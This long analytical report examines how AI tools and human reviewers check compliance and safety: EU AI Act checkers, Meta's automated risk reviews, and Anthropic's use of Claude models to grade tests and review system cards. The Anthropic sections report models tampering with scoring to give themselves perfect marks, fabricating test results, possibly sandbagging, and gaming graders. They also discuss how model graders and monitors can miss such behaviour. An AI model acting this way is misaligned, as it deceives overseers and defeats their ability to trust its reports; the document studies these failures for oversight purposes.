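Tao and colleagues did not calculate an error rate, because the correct classification often depends on details that their cases left open, but they did find individual mistakes. The TÜV Risk Navigator, a questionnaire without AI, treated all real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban applies only to law enforcement use in public places. A company with a lawful private system had to select "none of the practices mentioned" to continue, which would have left an inaccurate answer in its records.

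None of the 12 checkers tested whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. The maker of the CV screener might describe its product as sorting documents or as ranking people, and the result could depend on which description it chose. A user who disliked the result could go back and choose the other.

The study's clearest evidence about language models is two examples from the custom ChatGPT. In one, the checker wrongly classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when given the same prompt on GPT-5. In the other, the checker first wrongly answered "prohibited", then changed its answer to "high-risk" when the user objected.

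The user was right to object, but the same willingness to change an answer would be dangerous if a provider objected to "high-risk" because it wanted to hear "exempt". Two examples cannot show how often this happens. Both models are now old, though a user of a custom chatbot may not know which model it uses or when the supplier replaces it.

A faulty questionnaire gives the same wrong result to everyone who enters the same answers, so once someone discovers the fault, the questionnaire's operator can work out which users it affected. With a chatbot, the provider would need to save the whole conversation, including any answers the provider rejected, along with the date and the model version. This record would also help an authority judge whether a misclassification was deliberate.

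Six of the eight questionnaires came with a disclaimer. Tao and colleagues advise using checkers for initial orientation, not as evidence of compliance. A provider that filed a checker's printed result as its Article 6(4) documentation would be going against such a disclaimer.

### Testing a model on 339 invented systems

Measuring how well language models classify risk requires many cases with known answers. To create such cases for *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) read the Act themselves, turned its rules into flowcharts, and wrote a separate prompt for each of four risk levels. They then had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, invent 339 systems from these prompts. Each system's correct label is the risk level requested in its prompt.

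They tried the benchmark on a small model, mistral-small3.2, with a search tool that retrieved relevant articles of the Act. Precision is the share of the model's answers for a class that were correct, recall is the share of the systems in that class that the model identified, and F1 combines the two.

| Class | Systems | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
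| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited (transparency duties) | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The model looks worst on minimal-risk systems, where it misclassified about 70 of 99. Because minimal risk is the lowest class, every one of these errors rated the risk too high, which leads to unnecessary work.

For a provider, the more serious figure is the recall of 0.88 for high-risk systems, which means the model missed about ten of the 86. Davvetas and colleagues did not publish which classes it put those ten in. The model called about 30 systems minimal and was wrong about only one, so at most one of the missed systems is there. It classed the others as either "prohibited" or "limited". Anywhere from none to ten systems could therefore have escaped the high-risk duties, and F1 does not narrow that range.

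The benchmark's labels are also questionable. It classifies a system that manipulates social media to influence voters as high-risk, although Davvetas and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could be prohibited. They base the limited-risk class partly on Article 10, even though that article sets data requirements for high-risk systems. A model could therefore lose a point for getting the law right. The researchers checked some entries themselves but write that legal experts still need to validate the data.

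The descriptions are short and cover the provider's or deployer's role, the intended use, the type of system, the input data and the field of use. Exemptions under Article 6(3) tend to depend on details that they would leave out, such as how many search results a recruiter opens. The researchers also told the model to answer with a single word, which could not serve as documentation under Article 6(4) because that documentation needs reasons.

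Davvetas and colleagues present the run as a demonstration of the dataset, not a proper evaluation. A leading model of late 2026 would probably do much better, but it would still have to be tested on borderline cases, where a provider is most tempted to claim the exemption.

Cappelli et al. (2026), in *Evaluating GenAI for automated EU AI Act compliance against human experts* (*Discover Artificial Intelligence*), had experts review a similar tool, which combines a language model with a search of legal documents. The team tested it on realistic uses, including hiring, medical diagnosis and facial recognition in shops. The experts found it useful as a "pre-audit tool". It did well at assessing risk levels and suggesting improvements, but had more trouble with highly technical material and questions involving several laws.

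That second weakness matters for the CV screener because the Act takes its definition of profiling from the EU's data protection law. A tool that handles only the AI Act well could therefore miss the rule that removes the exemption. "Pre-audit" is a sensible description if an audit follows, but under Article 6 a provider that concludes it is exempt does not have to commission one.

### Instant decisions at Meta

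Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has automated a similar decision inside the company. Before changing a product, its teams consider whether the change could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. Until 2025, people did almost all of these reviews, and risk assessors had to approve a change before it could reach billions of users.

Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, an NPR article based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies areas of risk and sets requirements for addressing them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met those requirements.

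People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or where the team wants more feedback. But human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to request it.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it audited those decisions, and that human experts still handled "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and what it calls integrity, which covers violent content and falsehoods. Both could be true, since a change to teenagers' accounts might be trivial, but neither makes clear who decides that a change is low-risk, or on what evidence.

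If the questionnaire determines whether anyone else reviews a product, that decision depends on answers from the people who want to launch it. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have no incentive to prioritize privacy. Meta judges its product teams partly on how fast they launch. Krieger had seen earlier self-assessments turn into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Article 6(3) of the AI Act gives providers a similar opportunity to influence whether their own systems are scrutinized.

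There is a reasonable case for some automation. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, said that people can only do so much in a given time, though she also wanted human checks on the system. Krieger agreed that the process could be streamlined. Reviewers who spend time on routine changes have less attention for difficult ones, and two reviewers may treat the same change differently.

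The privacy group EPIC objects more fundamentally, arguing in *Does Meta Care About User Safety* that AI cannot accurately assess risks that depend on how people use a technology. It points out that Meta changed the rules for its chatbots only after news outlets reported sexual conversations with minors. That is a serious failure of review, but it does not show whether people or software would have been more likely to prevent it.

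### Fewer reviewers and a new description

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, more than 100 of them according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, gave no number. Both articles drew on a Business Insider report about a memo from Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product privacy and compliance, who told staff that Meta had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent and automated process and needed fewer roles.

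*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (Protti, March 2026) describes the finished programme, in which the AI fills in documentation in advance, finds the legal requirements that apply, and scans product proposals and code for problems during development. Meta wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". Protti writes that in most cases the AI does a first pass and experts "are double checking for accuracy".

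This may be the same process that produced the instant decisions of 2025, although it sounds more cautious. Protti does not say whether experts check every decision or only some. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. Even at 20,000, automating 90% would produce about 72 decisions every working day, and the company now has fewer people to check them.

If experts check one decision in twenty at random, they can estimate how often the AI is wrong, but each wrong decision still has a 95% chance of going unchecked. Meta could reduce that risk by checking more of the decisions that affect children or health data, provided the questionnaire identified them correctly. Protti says the programme works faster and more accurately, but gives no error rate. The most informative figure would be the share of checked decisions that experts overturn.

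### Who signs for Meta's privacy reviews

Meta's privacy reviews are a legal requirement as well as company policy. In 2019 the US government accused the company, then called Facebook, of breaking an earlier privacy settlement. The case ended with a $5 billion penalty and the *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The order binds the company for at least twenty years.

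The order requires a privacy review before the company introduces any "new or modified product, service, or practice" that involves users' information. The company must record the risks, the safeguards and the decision. If there is a material risk, it must also write a fuller report that lists any safeguards it rejected and explains why. The order's examples of material risk include products for minors and products involving health, financial or biometric data.

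These provisions do not require a human to conduct the review. An automated review could comply if it really assessed the risks and produced the required records. The order covers only privacy and the protection of users' information, so it does not govern Meta's reviews of violent content or falsehoods.

After each quarter, however, the chief executive and the designated compliance officers must sign a certification to the FTC that the privacy programme complies with the order in all material respects. They must also certify that the company has corrected or disclosed every material breach it is aware of. A second, annual certificate covers the whole order.

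The order names Mark Zuckerberg as the chief executive who signs, as long as he holds the post. One of the compliance officers must be the chief privacy officer for product, which was Protti's title when NPR reported on the plans. The executive who introduced the automated reviews therefore had to certify the programme that contained them.

Named people sign these certificates on the company's behalf, as with an EU declaration of conformity. But when the FTC announced the settlement in 2019, it warned that a false certificate would expose the signers to individual civil and criminal penalties.

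The order also protects signers who relied on the material it permits. Zuckerberg may base his quarterly certificate on his own knowledge, on certificates from "knowledgeable personnel" below him, and on summaries of the quarter's privacy reviews and data incidents. He does not have to read the reviews, and no chief executive could read tens of thousands of them. This makes the order more realistic than Rule 11 and much more forgiving. Under Rule 11, the lead lawyer in the Kansas patent case paid $3,000 for signing briefs he had not read.

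The weak point is lower down, among the managers who certify compliance to Zuckerberg. If the AI filled in the form, identified the requirements and made the decision, and the product team confirmed its own compliance, a manager may have no basis for certifying beyond what the system reported. The manager could check independently by having experts repeat some of the reviews without seeing the AI's answers and recording how often the experts and the AI disagreed. The order does not prescribe such a test for the people who certify.

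It does require an outside assessment every two years. The company chooses the assessor, but the FTC can reject its choice. The assessor must identify the evidence examined, explain why it was sufficient, and not base any finding primarily on management's assertions. It would therefore be hard for an assessor to accept a statement that the AI is accurate without testing some of its decisions.

After an independent assessment found "gaps and weaknesses" in Meta's privacy programme, the FTC alleged in May 2023 that the company had violated the 2020 order, as Appel (2023) reported. The FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order* set out stricter terms. The allegations show that signed certificates had not kept the FTC satisfied when people still did the reviews. They are not evidence against the automated reviews, which came later.

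Meta disputes the FTC's authority over their settlement. Its lawyer told a federal judge in Washington that the judge's court has exclusive jurisdiction, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. If the judge agrees, the FTC would probably have to ask the court for stricter terms instead of imposing them itself.

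## Anthropic's models as reviewers of Anthropic's safety assessments

Meta has published little about how well its automated reviews work, but Anthropic publishes far more about its safety assessments. With each major model, it releases a system card, a safety report that often exceeds 200 pages and covers what the model can do, how it behaved in tests and what risks Anthropic sees in it. Claude models now help produce these reports by repairing the software that runs the tests and grading the results. Since April 2026, they have also reviewed one section of the draft before publication.

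Anthropic's models review the alignment assessment section, which covers whether the model being assessed behaves as its developers intend, including when its inputs suggest that nobody is checking. The reviewer and the model being assessed both come from Anthropic, usually from the same model family, and in one case they were the same model.

### Opus 4.6 and the software that tested it

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, describes that case. Working under time pressure, staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, the software that sets the tasks, runs the model and records the scores. They also used it to analyse results and fix problems.

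Anthropic itself identified the main risk, which is that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could interfere with the software meant to measure it. The company added that hurried teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. It did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6 because it thinks its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model.

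The second reason is partly circular if any of that evidence passed through software that Opus 4.6 had repaired. Anthropic did not publish a list of the repairs, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of it did.

An honest mistake could also do damage. If a bug keeps a test of dangerous skills from recording some correct answers, and the model's repair removes the error message but not the bug, the score will be too low. The company might then choose weaker safeguards than the tested model needs. A log of every change the model made to the test code, with the name of the person who approved it, would let someone trace such an error later.

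People still made the decision that depended on these scores. Specialist teams wrote a report on the model's capabilities, and a separate internal team criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who administers Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks, then decided which level of safeguards to apply.

Anthropic could not rely much on the scores for one important question, whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely. The model had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which the company could easily rule this out. Anthropic based its answer mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could replace such a researcher with existing or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. Relying on staff reduced the influence of the repaired software,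 but it replaced test scores with the opinions of the developer's own employees.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed with the decision to release the model. But he thought the process behind that decision was "breaking down" and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

### Claude models as graders

Anthropic relies on models for grading because its tests produce far more text than people can read. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, experts manually inspected hundreds or thousands of the tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts generated. The largest behavioural test had about 2,600 sessions. In each, an investigator model put Opus 4.8 into simulated situations, such as a user asking for help with fraud, and a judge model scored its behaviour on several dozen measures.

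A smaller check in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows how people and models can divide this work. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a powerful model, in April but gave it only to selected partners. The company wanted to know whether the model had deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, graded 1,000 test transcripts for signs of this, and a researcher read every transcript it scored above a low threshold.

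That left twenty transcripts or parts of transcripts. The researcher judged that one showed behaviour related to deliberate underperformance. In two others, Mythos Preview had tampered with the scoring to give itself perfect marks, which is a good reason to be careful about letting a model repair test software. Several of the rest were harmless, and one was flagged because the grader had seen only part of a long transcript.

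The researcher could therefore correct false alarms. But Anthropic did not report that a person checked a sample of the other 980 or so transcripts, so the number of cases Sonnet 4.6 missed is unknown. Any process in which people read only what a model flags has the same weakness.

### The self-preference test

A Claude grader might also score another Claude model more leniently. The Mythos Preview card describes Anthropic's test for this. A small model wrote transcripts of an AI agent carrying out tasks, and in some of them the agent did something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The graders then scored how safely the agent had behaved. Anthropic told them in some runs that Claude had written the transcripts and in others that another company's model had. The true author was always the same, so any difference in scores came from what the graders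 were told.

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. An earlier version of Mythos Preview favoured them by less than 0.1, which was not significantly different from zero. Smaller models showed more favouritism. Haiku 4.5's was measurable, especially when the instructions reminded it that it was Claude, and Sonnet 4.6's was noticeable in three of the four versions of the test.

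Anthropic used Sonnet 4.6 to look for deliberate underperformance in Mythos Preview's transcripts. It did not report whether it told Sonnet 4.6 which model the transcripts came from, so the favouritism may not have affected that review. But the low figures for the Opus models do not establish that favouritism is low in every Claude model the company uses as a grader.

Even a small average favouritism can matter near a threshold. If graders give whole-number scores, an average favouritism of 0.2 could mean that one transcript in five gets a score one point too lenient. Some of those transcripts could then fall just below the score at which a person would read them.

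The test measures only the effect of a label. In explaining why it ran the test, Anthropic worried that a grader might recognise another Claude model by its style and judge it more leniently. But Anthropic deliberately excluded that possibility from the experiment by using transcripts from a model that was not among the graders. A grader that ignored the label could still favour a familiar style.

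The self-preference test also doesn't measure accuracy. A grader that missed every misleading statement, whichever company's name was on the transcript, would have a self-preference of zero. Two Claude models might agree that an evasive answer is acceptable because Anthropic trained both on similar ideas of good behaviour. The LessWrong essay *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this objection to the card as a whole, because most of the evaluators come from one model family and their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The essay still describes the card as unusually thorough and does not argue that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

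Reviewing a safety report also differs from scoring a transcript. The reviewer has to notice what the report leaves out, and it may favor the company that wrote the report as well as the model the report describes. Anthropic's test did not cover whether a reviewer notices omissions or favors the company.

### Four reviews of a near-final draft

Anthropic first printed a model's review of an alignment assessment in the Opus 4.7 card of 16 April 2026. Mythos Preview read a near-final draft of the assessment and had access to relevant internal Slack discussions. Its review described the draft as a fair summary but noted that some bullet points were somewhat mild and that staff had worked under time pressure. allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that the review also pointed to thinner evidence from internal use, and that Anthropic broadly agreed with the review.

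The company repeated the exercise for Opus 4.8 in May, Mythos 5 in June and Opus 5 in July. All three times, it printed the request in full. It asked the reviewer to compare the draft with the state of internal discussions and decide whether the draft contained material misrepresentations, left out important concerns or had other important shortcomings, leaving aside typing errors.

The reviewer could read many internal Slack channels that contained the vast majority of the discussion about the assessment. It could also direct subagents (additional copies of a model that each handle part of a task) to search for specific information. Anthropic told the reviewer to respect its wish not to reveal commercial secrets, draw attention to ways of misusing the model or publish claims it could not substantiate. Within those limits, the company preferred to be as open as possible. It also said it would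 like to publish the reviewer's opinion and asked for a short summary for that purpose.

| Card (2026) | Reviewer | Main reservations in the printed review | Anthropic's printed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, April | Mythos Preview | Mild summary bullet points; time pressure | Broadly agreed |
| Opus 4.8, May | Mythos Preview | No test for one worrying behaviour; two findings not clearly connected; one claim needed confirming | "Broadly reasonable"; agreed that better measurements would be ideal |
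| Mythos 5, June | Mythos Preview | Little on problems fixed during development; some detail withheld; reasons for some trade-offs not explained | "Broadly reasonable", but perhaps too warm in tone |
| Opus 5, July | Mythos 5 | Nothing on how the model manages other AI agents; overconfidence understated | "Broadly reasonable"; promised new tests |

All four reviews were favourable overall, which is equally consistent with honest drafts and with a lenient reviewer. The individual criticisms are more informative than the verdicts because a reader can compare them with the rest of the card.

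In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic reports that in roughly 0.1% of the training episodes it sampled, the model reasoned about how to satisfy its grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic was concerned that the model might prioritise appearing to succeed over succeeding, but concluded that the habit had not led to more bad behaviour in practice.

Mythos Preview objected that none of the tests looked specifically for a model that behaves well in order to do well in training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements. But the key findings in the published card still include the claim that the trend did not lead to more unwanted behaviour, without mentioning the missing test, which readers learn about only in the printed review. Mythos Preview had also advised staff to confirm that one claim applied to the final version of the model, and the printed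 response does not address this.

Mythos Preview, the reviewer, was also one of the two investigator models in the main behavioural test of Opus 4.8. It therefore helped produce evidence and then judged the company's account of that evidence in this card. Auditors have to avoid similar conflicts, in which they would be reviewing their own work.

### A review that mistook its subject

In the June review, published in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, Mythos Preview mistakenly wrote about "my alignment properties", as though the report it was reviewing were about itself rather than its successor. Anthropic left the error in the review and pointed it out in the caption.

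The company was right not to quietly correct the text. The error still matters because a reviewer may judge a system differently if it mistakes that system for itself. It also raises doubts about how closely the reviewer read other parts of the material.

Anthropic also thought the review's tone was slightly too warm, given a list of possible concerns that the model had supplied with it. The card does not include that list, so readers have only the review the model wrote for the public and the company's remark that the list was less flattering. Printing the list as well, with confidential items removed, would have let readers judge the difference.

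The review covered only the alignment section, and an error elsewhere in the card went uncorrected for over two weeks. The executive summary gave the overall alignment risk as "low", while the detailed risk section gave it as "very low". A later version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same models lists the correction, dated 25 June. The summary had made the model sound riskier than the company believed. A reviewer who saw only one section could just as easily have missed a mistake in the other direction.

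### What changed in the Opus 5 card

The July review is the best evidence that the practice can be useful. In the draft of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5 identified two omissions that an outside reader could hardly have found. The draft did not discuss internal reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5, when it directs other AI agents, can pass on their claims to the user without checking them. Mythos 5 also judged that the section on early use understated staff measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident statements and later retracted them.

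Anthropic responded that it would include settings with several agents in future assessments and develop new measures of overconfidence. The printed review ends with a sentence stating that "we" made revisions in response to it. This is confusing, because the card presents the whole passage as text that Mythos 5 suggested, and a reviewer cannot know what its readers will do next. The model may have written the sentence in anticipation, or staff may have added it. The card does not list the revisions. A short note comparing the draft before and after them would have been more useful than the sentence.

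The review's other assurances are harder to rely on. Mythos 5 reported that it had found no misrepresentation of the internal findings "it checked", but did not list those findings. The card for Mythos 5 describes a case in which the model claimed to have tested its work from end to end when it had not. Anthropic's monitoring found another case, in which the model invented the result of a check on whether a software package was authentic. Such fabrications occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses monitored. But a reviewer with any record of inventing checks should list the documents it read, so that a person can look at some of them.

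### The case for letting a model review the report

Outsiders have difficulty challenging a system card. They can test a released model, but they cannot see the early results that staff argued about or the concerns that nobody followed up. A model with access to the internal discussion can see much of this. If its review contradicts the system card and the company publishes the contradiction, the public learns something it could not otherwise know. One example is the material on AI agents that was missing from the Opus 5 draft.

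Speed is another advantage. Anthropic published at least five system cards between 7 April and 24 July 2026, and the one for Mythos 5 had more than 300 pages. A person new to the project would need a long time to read months of messages and compare them with the draft. A model can do it shortly before publication, when the text is nearly final but Anthropic can still change it.

Asking nearly the same question each time also makes the reviews easier to compare. If a company stopped publishing them, or changed the question to get a more favorable answer, readers could see the change.

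Anthropic calls the practice experimental and uses it in addition to its other checks. Its staff, its internal critics and outside testers such as the UK government's AI Security Institute still examine the models. The review is worth having if the alternative is the same card without it.

### Objections to the reviewer

The model's review is not an independent opinion, because Anthropic trained the model, wrote the question, chose the records the model could see and decided what to publish. Anthropic also did not report how many times it ran each review. Nothing in the cards suggests that it kept only the most favourable of several answers, but readers cannot rule this out. Anthropic could remove the doubt by stating the number of runs and keeping all of them for an outside assessor.

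Anthropic discovered by accident that Mythos Preview, unless told not to look at earlier reviews, would find the one it had written for Opus 4.7 and produce something very similar for Opus 4.8. Anthropic now includes a warning in its instructions to the model. Without the warning, readers would have received a review that looked specific to Opus 4.8 but was largely a copy.

Another limitation is that the reviewer only checks whether the card matches what staff were saying to one another. If everyone at the company had misread a test result, the card and the Slack messages would agree, and the reviewer would find no misrepresentation. It would also miss any concern that nobody wrote down. To verify a claim in the card, someone has to recheck the test data or repeat the test, preferably with tools that do not depend on Claude.

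Finally, the reviewer, like any model, has no licence or money to lose if it is wrong. Anthropic might retrain or replace a model that gave a bad review, but that would be a product decision. The company remains answerable for the whole card, including the review. The title pages list the company rather than individual authors, and its policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the final judgement on how a new model affects the company's assessment of risk.

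Readers would learn much more from a test on drafts with known faults than from further favourable reviews, as with models that judge compliance files. Here, staff would create the faults by deliberately removing or softening concerns from the internal discussions. The published results would show how much weight a finding of "no false statements" deserves.

### Outside reviewers with inside access

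Both Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outsiders see more of their internal work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

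In November 2026, OpenAI described its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The organisations each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors are more independent than a Claude reviewer because they have a different employer, can decide what to investigate within their access, and write their own conclusions. A METR employee who thinks a card is misleading can refuse to let METR's name be used to support it. Assessors can also ask staff questions, which may bring out a concern that nobody put in writing.

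METR's assessors are less independent than the comparison with bank examiners suggests. A bank examiner works for a public authority with legal powers to demand documents and order changes, whereas METR has access because Anthropic invited it. An assessor who hopes to keep that access has some reason to be tactful, and since METR works inside both companies, a disagreement with one could affect its relations with the other. Few people have the necessary skills, so this overlap will be hard to avoid for some time.

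Redactions cause less harm if readers can see where they are, as with blacked-out lines in a report. The Claude reviewers had to write a summary that already respected the company's limits on disclosure, which leaves no visible gaps. Mythos Preview partly made up for this in June by mentioning that commercial sensitivity had limited the detail in a few places.

Delays matter because customers will already have built products on a model if an assessor's criticism appears two months after its release. OpenAI can request a delay but not require one, and readers would benefit if assessors reported each request and how long they waited.

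The two kinds of review could support each other. A model can read a year of messages and list passages that seem to conflict with the draft. A METR employee with access to the same messages could check that list, ask the authors about the most serious items and publish the outcome. The employee would then be responsible for the opinion, and the model would have saved them weeks of reading.

### Liability for a false safety statement

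Publishing a system card was largely voluntary until January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. The Act applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power and places additional duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When these large developers release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A review by the developer's own model would not count as outside involvement. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic lists the Act among the laws its compliance framework is meant to satisfy.

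SB 53 prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The company pays the penalty, and the Act does not require a named executive to certify the report. By contrast, the order covering Meta's privacy programme requires Mark Zuckerberg to certify it.

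The prohibition covers less than a typical system card does. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as one involving biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. A false statement about whether Opus 5 tries to evade oversight could fall under the prohibition. An understated rate of overconfident answers, which Mythos 5 criticized, probably would not, though ordinary law on deceiving customers or investors might apply.

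For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue, and for a larger company it is a smaller share. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also allows fines for false statements, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines under the EU AI Act can be much larger. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. Anthropic's provider in Europe is its Irish subsidiary. The rule covers what a company tells the regulator, which may differ from what it publishes in a card.

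SB 53 makes an exception for a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The exception does not protect a sincere but careless developer, much as sincerity did not protect the lawyers in the Kansas patent case. A developer might cite a favourable review by its own model as evidence of reasonable care. A court should give that review little weight unless there is evidence that the model reliably catches errors, because the developer controlled nearly everything about the review.

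An unfavourable review could matter more. If a model warned that a draft left out evidence of a catastrophic risk, and the company published the draft unchanged, the attorney general could use the warning to argue that the omission was unreasonable. That gives developers some reason to take such reviews seriously, but also a reason not to ask for them. Requiring developers that use these reviews to keep every run and record what they changed in response would reduce the temptation to keep only the favourable ones.

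SB 53 also protects Anthropic employees who assess these risks from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that a card breaks the law and report it to the attorney general. Such an employee may read the same Slack messages as the model and reach the same conclusion, but can report it without waiting for Anthropic to decide what to publish.

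## Whether a human reviewer or a second model catches the errors

Judges punish lawyers for not checking because they assume that a check would have caught the error. That assumption is safe for an invented case, which anyone can look up, but much less safe when the error is a wrong risk classification or when the reviewer has already read dozens of plausible paragraphs that afternoon.

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, analysed the New York court system's full set of AI rules and guidelines and found that they rely on "uncalibrated human review". To decide how much to check, reviewers need to know how often, how badly and how visibly a tool fails, but Williams finds that existing research barely describes any of this. The bar's requirement of an "appropriate degree" of verification has the same gap. Experiments have, however, studied what people do when a machine gives them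 a wrong answer.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

The clearest experiment comes from medicine. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half the doctors were given the model's normal recommendations, while for the other half the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

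The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

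The 14-point drop is an average over six cases, and the advice contained errors in only three of them. If accuracy on the other three didn't change, it fell by about 28 points on the flawed cases. The trial compared good advice with bad, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have done better without a model. It also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it. It does show that flawed advice still lowered the doctors' accuracy substantially after 20 hours of training.

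Experience seems to help more, though not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, while inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The system was simulated and was not a language model, but the setup resembles ordinary work with a good model, which is right often enough that people become less careful.

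*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested a larger group of people who were not professionals. The 1,372 participants solved puzzles adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong, and the researchers secretly varied whether the AI assistant was right. Compared with accuracy among people who had no assistant, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. Time pressure, feedback and payment for correct answers all changed overall performance, but faulty AI answers lowered accuracy in every condition.

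Warnings are harder to assess, because none of these experiments compared warned reviewers with unwarned ones. No one appears to have published a finished experiment in which auditors review a language model's output containing planted errors. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments on auditors. They predict that automation will reduce auditors' motivation, and with it the quality of their judgement.

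### Law students checking court files

The best legal evidence is more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task much like a compliance assessment. A default judgment is a ruling against a defendant who never responded. In debt cases in Los Angeles, court staff check the plaintiff's file against a list of statutory requirements, with no opponent to point out faults.

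The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly divided them into groups. Each student reviewed 12 files, with up to ten minutes for each. One group also saw recommendations from an assistant built on GPT-4.1, with the supporting quotes and tables highlighted in the original documents. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and took 26% less time.

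In this experiment, the students caught most of the assistant's errors, which were its own rather than planted. But across several requirements, they accepted some wrong recommendations on files that unassisted students had judged correctly.

Average accuracy makes reviewers look better at catching defects than they were, because most files were sound. The share of defective files they caught should matter more to an assessor, and those results are mixed. The share rose from 61% to 94% for the 18 files that asked for more than the original complaint allowed. It fell from 68% to 63%, a difference of one file, for the 19 files with a faulty address for the debtor. Both groups missed half of the six files with gaps in the chain of title, the documents showing who had owned the debt. Much of the gain in accuracy came from students rejecting fewer sound files.

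How much time reviewers have may matter a good deal. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on a case. Of 92 requests that the researchers sampled, the court had rejected none on these requirements, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The unassisted students, who had more time and an explicit checklist, caught 73% of such serious defects. This comparison was not randomised, so the checklist could account for as much of the difference as the extra time.

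### Looking up a citation and remaking a judgement

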